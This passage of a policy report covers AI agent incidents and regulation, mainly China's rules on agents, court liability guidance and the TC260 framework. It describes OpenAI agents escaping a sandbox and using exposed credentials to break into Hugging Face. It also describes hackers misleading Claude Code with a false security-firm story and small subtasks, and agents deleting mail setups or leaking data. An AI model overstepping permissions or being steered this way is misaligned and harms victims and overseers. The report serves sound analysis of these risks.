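The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control for part of July, because its agents were doing things it had forbidden, outside limits it thought were working. It regained control soon after it understood what was happening. The panel doesn't predict a more severe loss of control, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

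There is less evidence for the panel's stronger claim, that agents can adopt goals of their own. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to help the group, but the group was still trying to beat the scorer. In its cases, Anthropic found no agent pursuing a goal beyond the assigned exercise. So far, the incidents show agents pursuing a narrow goal in ways their developers did not intend, which can do a lot of harm.

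### What each explanation implies for regulation

If the panel is right, rules have to cover agents before they go on sale. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a duty that begins at sale would not have applied to it. Regulators would also need to examine the system around a model, including its tools, connections and monitoring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* makes no recommendations, but it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. The panel's statement gives incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as examples.

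Tucker and colleagues' explanation implies that the company should pay for the damage, whatever the cause inside the model. This would give companies a reason to fix dull problems such as shared passwords and ignored alerts. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's brief, which warns that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI, and that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover. In the Hugging Face case, causation is unusually clear because OpenAI has admitted what its agents did. Whether OpenAI took reasonable care is more open to dispute. The warnings in May and June count against it, while the previously unknown flaws might help its defence. In Anthropic's cases, a court might also have to divide the blame with Irregular.

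More basically, liability only works if victims know who harmed them. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without a duty to report such incidents, a company that kept quiet might never face a claim.

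## Records of misuse and everyday failures

Nobody told the agents in those tests to attack outside companies. In ordinary use, agents also cause harm when people deliberately use them against others, or when the agents accidentally damage someone's data, finances or reputation. The public record of deliberate attacks is growing, but accidents are much less well documented.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

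In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

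The hackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code and used MCP to connect it to standard security-testing tools, most of them open source. After a person entered a target, the scaffold split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate subagents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing a client's defences. This was misuse rather than misalignment, because the model did what its users asked on the basis of a false story.

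People still made the main decisions. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and build an attack that used it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the requests, which reached several per second. That is far faster than anyone could type, so it is good evidence that software was running the individual steps. The percentage is a rougher estimate, because there is no obvious way to weigh many network scans against one decision to target a government agency.

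The agent was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably less of an obstacle now, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with nobody directing them.

We can be confident that an AI agent carried out these attacks, because Anthropic has the logs. We are less sure who was behind them. Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers and their methods, says only that the group has a "likely China nexus". The logs cover only Claude, so Anthropic couldn't see what the hackers did with other models. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, no developer would have had logs to search.

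### Attacks in autumn 2026

A year later, attackers no longer had to build a scaffold themselves because they could download one of several programs that security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes these as agents built for hacking that pursue a goal set by the operator, often against many targets at once.

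The most prominent is ARTEX, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July 2026. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but the growth suggests that withdrawing an open tool does little to limit its spread once people have copied it.

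On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that the agency links the rise to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents, which makes the link to AI fairly firm, but "marked" does not specify how large the rise was.

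The evidence was also very recent. Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since attackers could be using AI more often without exploiting more flaws overall, or the evidence may have changed as more reports came in.

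The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, published on 5 December 2026, warns of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" for what others call "artificial intelligence". Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) traces this to a Trump administration executive order, so the phrase doesn't mean that the tools are smarter than people.

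The FBI draws on its investigations and on reports from victims and others. It lists several signs that an attacker is using an agent: faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and use of credentials the attacker has only just found. Adapting to failures is better evidence than speed alone, because ordinary scripts are fast too. ARTEX may also leave its name in the traffic it sends, though attackers can remove the name.

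The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no number of incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, was slightly more specific. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA also doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, as The Hacker News points out.

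The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, but planted malware at only nine of them. Microsoft described a separate campaign in which another group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several of those attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Both companies sell security products, but the role of AI is easier to establish in their cases than in a national total because they link the cases to a specific tool and a specific group.

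The Japanese figures are the most precise but the weakest evidence about AI. Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily rate rose from about 10 to about 52.

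The reports count breaches regardless of what tools the attackers used. *Double Trouble* says only that many are "thought" to involve AI, and Xinhua doesn't mention AI at all. One attack can also produce many reports. If a cloud provider loses data belonging to 50 client companies, the commission may receive a report from each of them. But the preliminary figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they may understate the problem. Something clearly changed in October, and the timing fits the British and American warnings, but the Japanese data can't show how much of the rise came from agents.

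### How much ordinary security would prevent

The agencies that issued these warnings also say the attacks are mostly preventable. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new abilities, and that good security practice would stop "nearly everything" it had seen. CISA agrees that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further.

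This counts against the idea that agents have made existing defences obsolete, but speed and scale still matter a great deal when defences are incomplete. Suppose a company has fixed 99 of 100 possible weaknesses. An attacker with time to try ten at random has a 10% chance of finding the remaining one, while software that tries all 100 will find it every time. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes".

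The agencies can also judge only the attacks they know about. Current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from the NCSC's sample. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. In a December follow-up, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC said that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

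Some of the FBI's advice is for organisations that run their own agents. To limit the damage from prompt injection, it says that a system that reads outside material, such as invoices or customers' e-mails, must not be able to make payments or change records or settings without human approval. It also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones limited to a specific task. An attacker who steals one of these has less time to use it and can do less with it.

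### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw shows how quickly an agent with broad permissions can spread. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of the free software in November 2025, and it has had its present name since the end of January 2026. Users send it requests through a messaging app, and it carries them out on a computer using a language model they choose.

OpenClaw became a craze in China, where its logo earned it the nickname "lobster". Individuals, companies and local governments adopted it, according to MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026). By March, the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation, as Jiang reports in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), so people who had never managed a server could run an agent on one.

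On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued a risk alert calling OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that an attacker who got in could easily take full control of the system, and that careless installation and use had already caused serious security problems. *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (TechNode, 2026) lists the dangers as leaked credentials, accidental deletion of data, malicious plugins and several known medium- to high-severity vulnerabilities.

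These problems made one another worse. OpenClaw needs wide access to be useful, so a flaw that would be minor in a calendar app could expose everything its owner could reach. Running it on a rented cloud server keeps it away from the files on a laptop, but may leave it open to the internet if nobody restricts access. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that on 13 March a security centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet and that their number was growing rapidly.

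CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China followed on 22 March with guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, summarised in China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). The two organisations advise individuals to install OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated environment, never give it administrator rights and keep sensitive personal data out of it. They advise cloud providers to assess its security and strengthen the protection of their servers.

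The advice for individuals is sound but hard to follow. For example, an assistant that has no access to sensitive data can't book a trip that requires a passport number. The advice for cloud providers may do more good, because one provider can change the default settings for all its customers.

Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) passed on the Chinese warning in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), which points to risks for sectors such as finance and energy. In separate advice, *OpenClaw*, ThaiCERT says that the software's security isn't yet mature and that using it in a company's live systems carries significant risks.

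Records of the actual damage are much vaguer than the warnings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. One entry, *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), reports that OpenClaw caused data leaks, takeovers by attackers and fraud. But the summary is AI-generated and doesn't name victims or give the number of cases or the amount of money lost. It gives researchers a reason to look for evidence of fraud, but they can't use it to measure how much occurred.

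### Accidents and who pays for them

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026) includes reports of users who received unexpectedly high bills because their agents ran continuously. An agent that checks for new messages every ten minutes and sends the model 50,000 tokens each time would use 7.2 million tokens a day. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $650 a month, even if no messages arrive.

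The table sets these bills beside three cases from earlier sections. The two e-mail cases come from Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, where researchers were trying to make agents misbehave. The other two come from ordinary use.

| What the agent did | Permission that made it possible | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ran up large bills by working continuously | Use of a paid service charged to the user | The user |
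| Reset its whole mail setup to get rid of one message | Unrestricted command-line access | The agent's owner, who hadn't asked for the deletion |
| Disclosed a Social Security number inside a forwarded e-mail | Access to a whole mailbox and the ability to share its contents | In real use, the person whose number it was |
| Published a personal attack on a software maintainer | The ability to post online without approval | The maintainer |

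In the last two cases, the loss falls on someone who never chose to use the agent and had no say in its permissions. An owner can weigh convenience against risk, but has less reason to be careful when a mistake would harm someone else.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in each case, whatever the agent's reason for acting. A monthly spending cap limits the bill even if the user forgets that the agent is running. An agent that can archive e-mail but can't reset the mail program can make only small mistakes.

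### Missing counts

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Japan requires companies to report breaches of personal data, but its published figures don't show which ones involved AI. Anthropic voluntarily published its account of the espionage campaign. The OECD's monitor depends on press reports, so it will miss small accidents that no journalist hears about, such as an agent deleting someone's holiday photos. Companies may also prefer not to disclose more serious failures, such as an agent deleting a customer database.

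Nobody counts how many tasks agents carry out either, so trends in accidents are hard to interpret. If accidents double in a year while the number of tasks triples, the accident rate per task falls by a third.

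## China's rules for agents: policy, binding measures and court guidance

On 8 May 2026, China issued a national policy specifically on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. It came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), together with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the country's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The Opinions don't bind companies, and the rules that do mostly cover other subjects, such as generated content, personal data or phones. Whether enforceable rules apply to an agent in China therefore depends more on what data it handles and where it runs than on what it can do.

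The CAC based the policy on agents' high autonomy and broad permissions, which create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunction, according to *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026). Earlier sections describe several such failures.

The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This definition is broader than a language model with tools, and the document also covers cleaning robots and warehouse machines. It sets no minimum level of autonomy. That would be a serious omission in a law, because a company would need to know whether an agent that asks for approval before every click counts, but it matters little yet because the policy has no penalties.

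### Which decisions stay with the user

The Opinions divide decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

For the Lisbon trip, the user might reserve the choice of dates and budget, require authorisation for each payment and leave the fare search to the agent. This is an illustration, because the Opinions don't assign particular actions to the classes. Geopolitechs lists questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or e-mail customers automatically.

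Classifying decisions has an advantage over grading whole products, because one product can operate at several levels of autonomy. ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so a rule for level 4 agents would apply to it only some of the time, whereas a rule requiring authorisation for payments would apply whenever it tried to make one.

The final say is harder to guarantee. For irreversible actions, it is worth something only if the agent has to ask first.

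An agent can also exceed its authorisation without breaking into anything if its permissions are broader than its instructions, as with the €5,000 card. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online article republished by the financial website 东方财富网, reports that a Chinese research institute has warned of a worse case, in which an agent finds and uses more powerful credentials without asking the user, leaving no record of approval. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they used exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face.

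The Opinions call for built-in rules and guardrails to limit what agents do, and for research into blockchain and similar technologies to make their behaviour traceable in key uses. An ordinary log on a separate, protected system might work just as well.

### Two tiers of supervision

The amount of supervision depends on where an agent is used and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses are acceptable and apply measures such as testing, recalls and filing, which means registering a system with the authorities and submitting information about it. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessments and reports, rules set by platforms, and industry self-regulation.

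The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment in finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. This prediction is reasonable because the Opinions also support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

Sorting agents by sector works best for specialised products, because a general-purpose agent can move between sectors from one request to the next. Claude Code is an office tool when a programmer uses it to fix a website, but hackers have also used it to attack government agencies and chemical manufacturers. OpenClaw, which might also be classed as office software, can reach its owner's bank account. Regulators could address this by considering an agent's permissions, and the Opinions allow for this because they refer to potential impact as well as area of use.

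Recalls are also limited because a provider can't retrieve copies of an open-source program such as ARTEX from other people's computers, though it can withdraw or change an agent that runs on its own servers.

### Nineteen uses and two adoption targets

More of the document is about promoting agents than supervising them. Of its 38 numbered items, ten are under the heading of security and 19 describe uses that the government wants to develop. Two of these uses are in research, five in industry, three in consumer services, four in public welfare and five in government and public order. They include writing software, diagnosing crop pests, online shopping, medical imaging and reviewing evidence in court.

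Several of the 19 uses fall in sectors where Geopolitechs expects stricter supervision. The government is therefore encouraging hospitals and banks to develop agents before it has settled what requirements those agents must meet. The Opinions call for starting with easier uses and moving step by step (bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on China), but they don't say which uses are easy.

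The State Council, China's cabinet, had already set numerical targets for adoption in its August 2025 "AI+" plan, *关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). The plan calls for adoption of "new-generation" smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The passage setting these targets doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or something else. It also combines devices with agents, so sales of new phones might count towards the total. For both reasons, the targets can't be compared directly with the 40.3% of Chinese enterprises said to have adopted agents by mid-2026.

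Local governments have taken up the targets. Chongqing's five-year plan for AI, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% adoption target for 2030. The same passage calls for safety governance to be "basically" complete by then, but gives no number. Officials can easily show whether they have met the adoption target, but not the safety one, which could lead them to put adoption first.

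Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way." It reports that many Chinese experts find scenarios of agents escaping control unrealistic, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. This is largely right for a booking agent, since a bank can decline a payment regardless of what the agent does, but such limits can fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

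### The 15 July mistake

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, and Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, records only their adoption on 8 May. Some trade publications wrongly report that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, a date that belongs to a separate set of measures on human-like AI services.

Chinese authorities issue many kinds of document with similar English names, so they are easy to confuse. The national legislature passes laws. Regulators such as the CAC issue "measures" and "provisions", which can impose duties on companies. "Opinions" usually set out policy for other officials to carry out. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* classes the Implementation Opinions as a policy document and finds that China has no dedicated binding rules for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils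 guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's English website, calls them "guidelines".

The wording of the Opinions supports this reading. Many items begin with verbs such as "explore", "encourage" or "study". Even the stricter tier operates "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a regulator can recall a hospital agent only if another rule gives it that power.

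The Opinions still matter to companies because they indicate what later rules may require. A broader AI law may also follow, though no official draft has appeared. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and on the day the Opinions came out, the State Council published a plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation.

### Rules on content and companionship

China's main binding rules on generative AI date from 2023, when chatbots were the chief concern. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. Legal 500 lists duties to train on lawful data, protect personal information, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output, handle complaints and protect minors. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a filing and a security assessment before launch.

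These measures apply to the answers a public booking agent writes to its users, but do little about the actions it takes. For example, an agent could describe a hotel accurately, in lawful and inoffensive language, and then book the wrong one. The measures don't cover an agent that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company isn't offering it to the public.

Older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have a similar focus, as do the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content. A national enforcement campaign that the CAC began in April 2026 did too. According to Legal 500, it targeted missing filings, weak security reviews, poor management of training data, unlabelled content and false or harmful information. Chinese regulators are therefore enforcing AI rules, but mostly against problems that also arise with chatbots.

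The human-like interaction measures, in force since July 2026, regulate services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. AI companions are the typical case. The measures cover customer-service bots and learning assistants only if they provide this kind of interaction.

Providers must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. They must not encourage self-harm, foster emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent to serve children under 14. If a user seems to be in extreme distress or serious danger, the provider must step in and, where necessary, alert an emergency contact. A provider must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet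 regulator after a major technical change, or once the service reaches a certain size, such as a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

These rules don't cover an ordinary booking agent because it doesn't offer emotional companionship. They could apply if a company gave a companion chatbot the ability to book holidays. The ban on emotional manipulation would then apply if the chatbot pressed a lonely user to choose an expensive hotel, but not if it went over the user's budget by mistake.

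### Rules that reach actions

Data protection law applies to agents even when they publish nothing, because it regulates what organisations do with information whether or not anyone else reads it. The Personal Information Protection Law applies when an agent handles a passport number or opens a mailbox, and the Data Security Law covers other important data. These laws could have applied to the laboratory agent that disclosed a Social Security number if the same thing had happened to a real person in China. They would not help a user whose agent had correct data but made the wrong booking.

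The Cybersecurity Law also applies to agents where network security is at stake. A 2025 amendment added Article 20 on AI, which mainly directs the state to support AI while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. It matters because it gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific rules later.

The ethics review measures, in force since March 2026, may matter more for highly autonomous agents. Universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees to review their work. Outside experts must also review three types of high-risk project, including highly autonomous decision-making in situations with safety or health risks.

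These measures apply during research and development, so they could cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An ethics committee could at least ask which systems such a model's agents can access and who monitors them.

### Agents built into phones

On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced requirements for phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with a preinstalled agent. These devices already need a permit to connect to China's telecoms networks, and the ministry is using that permit system to supervise their agents. Xinhua reports that the notice covers permissions and how agents carry out tasks, as well as data security. It is therefore one of the few binding measures in China that address what an agent does.

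Manufacturers must show during network-access testing that the agent works properly with the device. They must also assess the risk of fraud and test the device's defences against it, according to National Business Daily (2026). Each agent should have a unique identity code based on national standards. After receiving a permit, the manufacturer must keep the device consistent with the version that passed testing, report major changes to the ministry and carry out any further testing required.

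Under the notice, a manufacturer must prepare a plan, obtain an expert assessment and consult others before offering users an update for devices already in use. Otherwise, a phone could pass these tests with an agent that asks before every payment, then receive an update a month later that lets the agent pay without asking.

The notice also promotes, but does not require, a system in which app developers declare whether agents may operate their apps. An airline, for example, could then refuse to let customers' agents use its app. Agent developers must publish a list of compatible devices in the product's settings, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), an article republished from Shanghai Securities News.

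The permit system gives the ministry leverage over manufacturers, because a phone without a permit can't connect to the network. But the tests cover only devices with an agent already installed, not an agent that runs on a cloud server or a copy of OpenClaw that someone installs on a laptop.

The table compares how these instruments apply to an agent that mainly takes actions, such as making bookings, rather than producing text or images for the public.

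| Instrument | Legal force | Does it reach an agent that acts but publishes nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions (May 2026) | Policy, no penalties | Yes, but only as guidance |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Only what a public service writes to its users, not its actions |
| Human-like interaction measures (July 2026) | Binding | No, unless it also provides emotional companionship |
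| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Statute, mainly directed at the state | Not directly, though the law's general security duties can apply |
| Data protection laws | Binding | Yes, when it handles personal or important data |
| Ethics review measures (March 2026) | Binding | Yes, during development |
| Notice on agent devices (November 2026) | Binding through network permits | Yes, if it comes installed on a phone or similar device |
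| Supreme People's Court opinion (September 2026) | Guidance to courts on binding law | Yes, once someone sues over harm |

### How courts decide who pays

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on disputes involving AI. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, not a law or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but it has considerable practical weight because it guides courts throughout China in applying existing laws.

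Under Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion (2026), a person or company is liable for harm caused through AI only if it was at fault, unless a law specifically sets a stricter standard. The victim generally has to prove the fault. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, that a party that is not at fault is not liable under this rule.

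The AI itself can't be liable. To judge fault, courts should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. For developers and providers, they should also consider what precautions were taken and what was technically possible. For users, they should consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

The opinion lists autonomy as a factor without settling whether it counts for or against a provider. A court might expect more precautions from a company that sells an agent able to pay without approval, because the company chose a riskier design. But the company could also argue that it couldn't foresee what such an agent would do. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, a commentary for Guangming Daily, criticises the opinion for leaving the standard of fault too unclear to apply easily.

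Sun Haoliang's article *规则转译* (Legal Daily, 2026) says that product liability applies to self-driving cars and similar physical AI products, so the main question is whether the product was defective. A court should consider the product's purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. Fault is the usual test for generative AI because it mainly produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone.

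That distinction makes sense for chatbots but is less convincing for agents. An agent has no physical form, but it can empty a bank account or delete a company's records. If a court treats it as a generative AI service, the victim has to prove fault even though the agent caused the loss directly.

In existing cases, Chinese courts appear to hold AI providers liable only when they are at fault. In what Legal 500 describes as China's first case on AI "hallucination", or false output, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, and has no legal personality. It also held that the company wasn't bound by its chatbot's promise to compensate the user if its answer was wrong. In another case, a court held a platform liable for defamation after its AI search tool produced false information about someone. Providers can therefore be liable under a fault rule, depending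 on what they did to prevent and correct the error.

The court tried to protect both the industry and its customers. It told the press that the rules should support innovation, while members of its judicial committee wanted to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety (People's Court Daily, 2026, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*). The opinion's success will depend on what evidence victims can get, because proving that a provider ignored a warning requires records that the provider holds. Zhao notes that courts may require developers to produce technical records in copyright cases, and that good records may affect how courts judge liability more generally.

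*以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that a person who offers an open-source code module free of charge and openly explains its functions and security risks may escape liability. Shen justifies this by saying that the author can't control what others later do with the code. Victims of agents such as OpenClaw might then have a claim only against whoever ran the agent. But the exemption appears in the part of the opinion on intellectual property, so it may not cover other kinds of harm.

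### The trip-booking agent

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon lives in Shanghai, and the agent spends €970 despite the €900 limit. The Opinions encourage the use of agents for bookings, tourism and online payments, and this agent would probably fall into the lower-risk tier. Its provider would assess its own compliance.

The binding rules depend on how the traveller gets the agent. If it is a public service, the generative AI measures cover the text it writes. If it comes installed on a phone, the manufacturer must submit the device to the ministry's tests. If the traveller's employer built it for staff, neither rule applies. Data protection law covers the passport number in all three cases. The phone tests may require the agent to ask the traveller before it pays, but none of the other rules do.

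The traveller could go to court, and the result would depend on why the agent overspent. If the budget was left out when the conversation was summarised, the provider would have trouble defending itself, because software can easily store a spending limit separately and check it before each payment. If the traveller saw the €970 total and approved it, the provider would have a much better defence. The user agreement may also matter, because the traveller has a contract with the provider as well as a possible claim for fault.

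Several companies may share the blame. For example, the hotel connector may have left out tax while the provider failed to check the final total. Under the Civil Code, courts divide liability according to each party's responsibility, or equally if they can't determine the shares. The Supreme People's Court's opinion uses the same approach for accidents involving driver-assistance systems, according to CCTV News. With an equal split, each company would owe €35 of the €70 excess. Few people would sue over such a sum, so liability alone gives providers little reason to prevent small errors, even if they make thousands of them.

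Liability for prompt injection is harder to assign. If a fraudster uses a fake hotel's web page to trick the agent into paying, the fraudster is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. The provider could argue that it used the best available defences and that no known defence stops every attack. Courts should consider what was technically possible, so this argument might succeed, and the traveller would then bear the loss.

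### The hospital agent

A hospital in Shanghai might use an agent to analyse scans, draft treatment plans and schedule operations. The Opinions encourage all of these uses too. But healthcare is very likely to count as a sensitive sector, so regulators could require filing and testing, and could recall the agent, where other laws give them the power. This is more than a remote possibility, because China's health and medical-products authorities already regulate AI in healthcare.

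The hospital agent is also subject to binding rules that mostly don't apply to the booking agent. Chinese data protection law gives health information extra protection as sensitive data. If the agent makes highly autonomous decisions about patients, its developers need an expert ethics review. However, the generative AI measures may not apply if only hospital staff use the agent.

Whether an agent needs the expert review depends on what "highly autonomous" means. A developer might avoid the review by having a doctor approve each treatment plan. This would make patients safer if the doctor has time to read the plans. But a doctor who has to approve 200 plans a day could develop approval fatigue and stop reading them carefully, which would make the agent more autonomous in practice than it is formally.

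If the agent recommends a wrong dose that harms a patient, a court would look for fault among the developer, the provider and the hospital. The hospital knows the patient and can check the dose, so it may be better placed than the developer to foresee and prevent the injury. If the same software controls a surgical robot, product liability could apply to the robot's manufacturer, and the patient would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Patients with the same injury from the same software error could therefore have very different chances of compensation, depending on whether the software controlled a robot or advised a person.

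## China's safety framework, standards and industry pledges

A court deciding whether the hospital agent's provider was careless could look to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for what a careful provider does. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, released the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week. It worked under the CAC's guidance, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies.

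Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can use it as a benchmark when they assess companies.

The framework covers all of AI and uses a broad sense of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260's list of risks runs from false answers to foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Agents have their own category in the list and a nine-page appendix on managing their risks, the longest of the three appendices.

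### Four kinds of agent risk

TC260 sorts agent risks by the part of the agent that goes wrong. The last column applies each one to the Lisbon trip.

| Risk | What TC260 includes | What could happen to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authorisation | An impostor gets the agent to book on the traveller's card |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, straying from the task, hijacked goals | The agent applies the €900 limit to the hotel alone |
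| Tool use | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated results, overload | A tampered hotel connector returns a false price |
| Memory | Keeping data it shouldn't, distortion, contamination, theft | A planted "preference" for one hotel chain steers later bookings |

These categories help an engineer decide where to put a fix, though one attack can involve all four. Text on a hotel page might change the agent's plan, make it call the payment tool, exploit a card limit that is too high, and leave a false preference in memory for next time.

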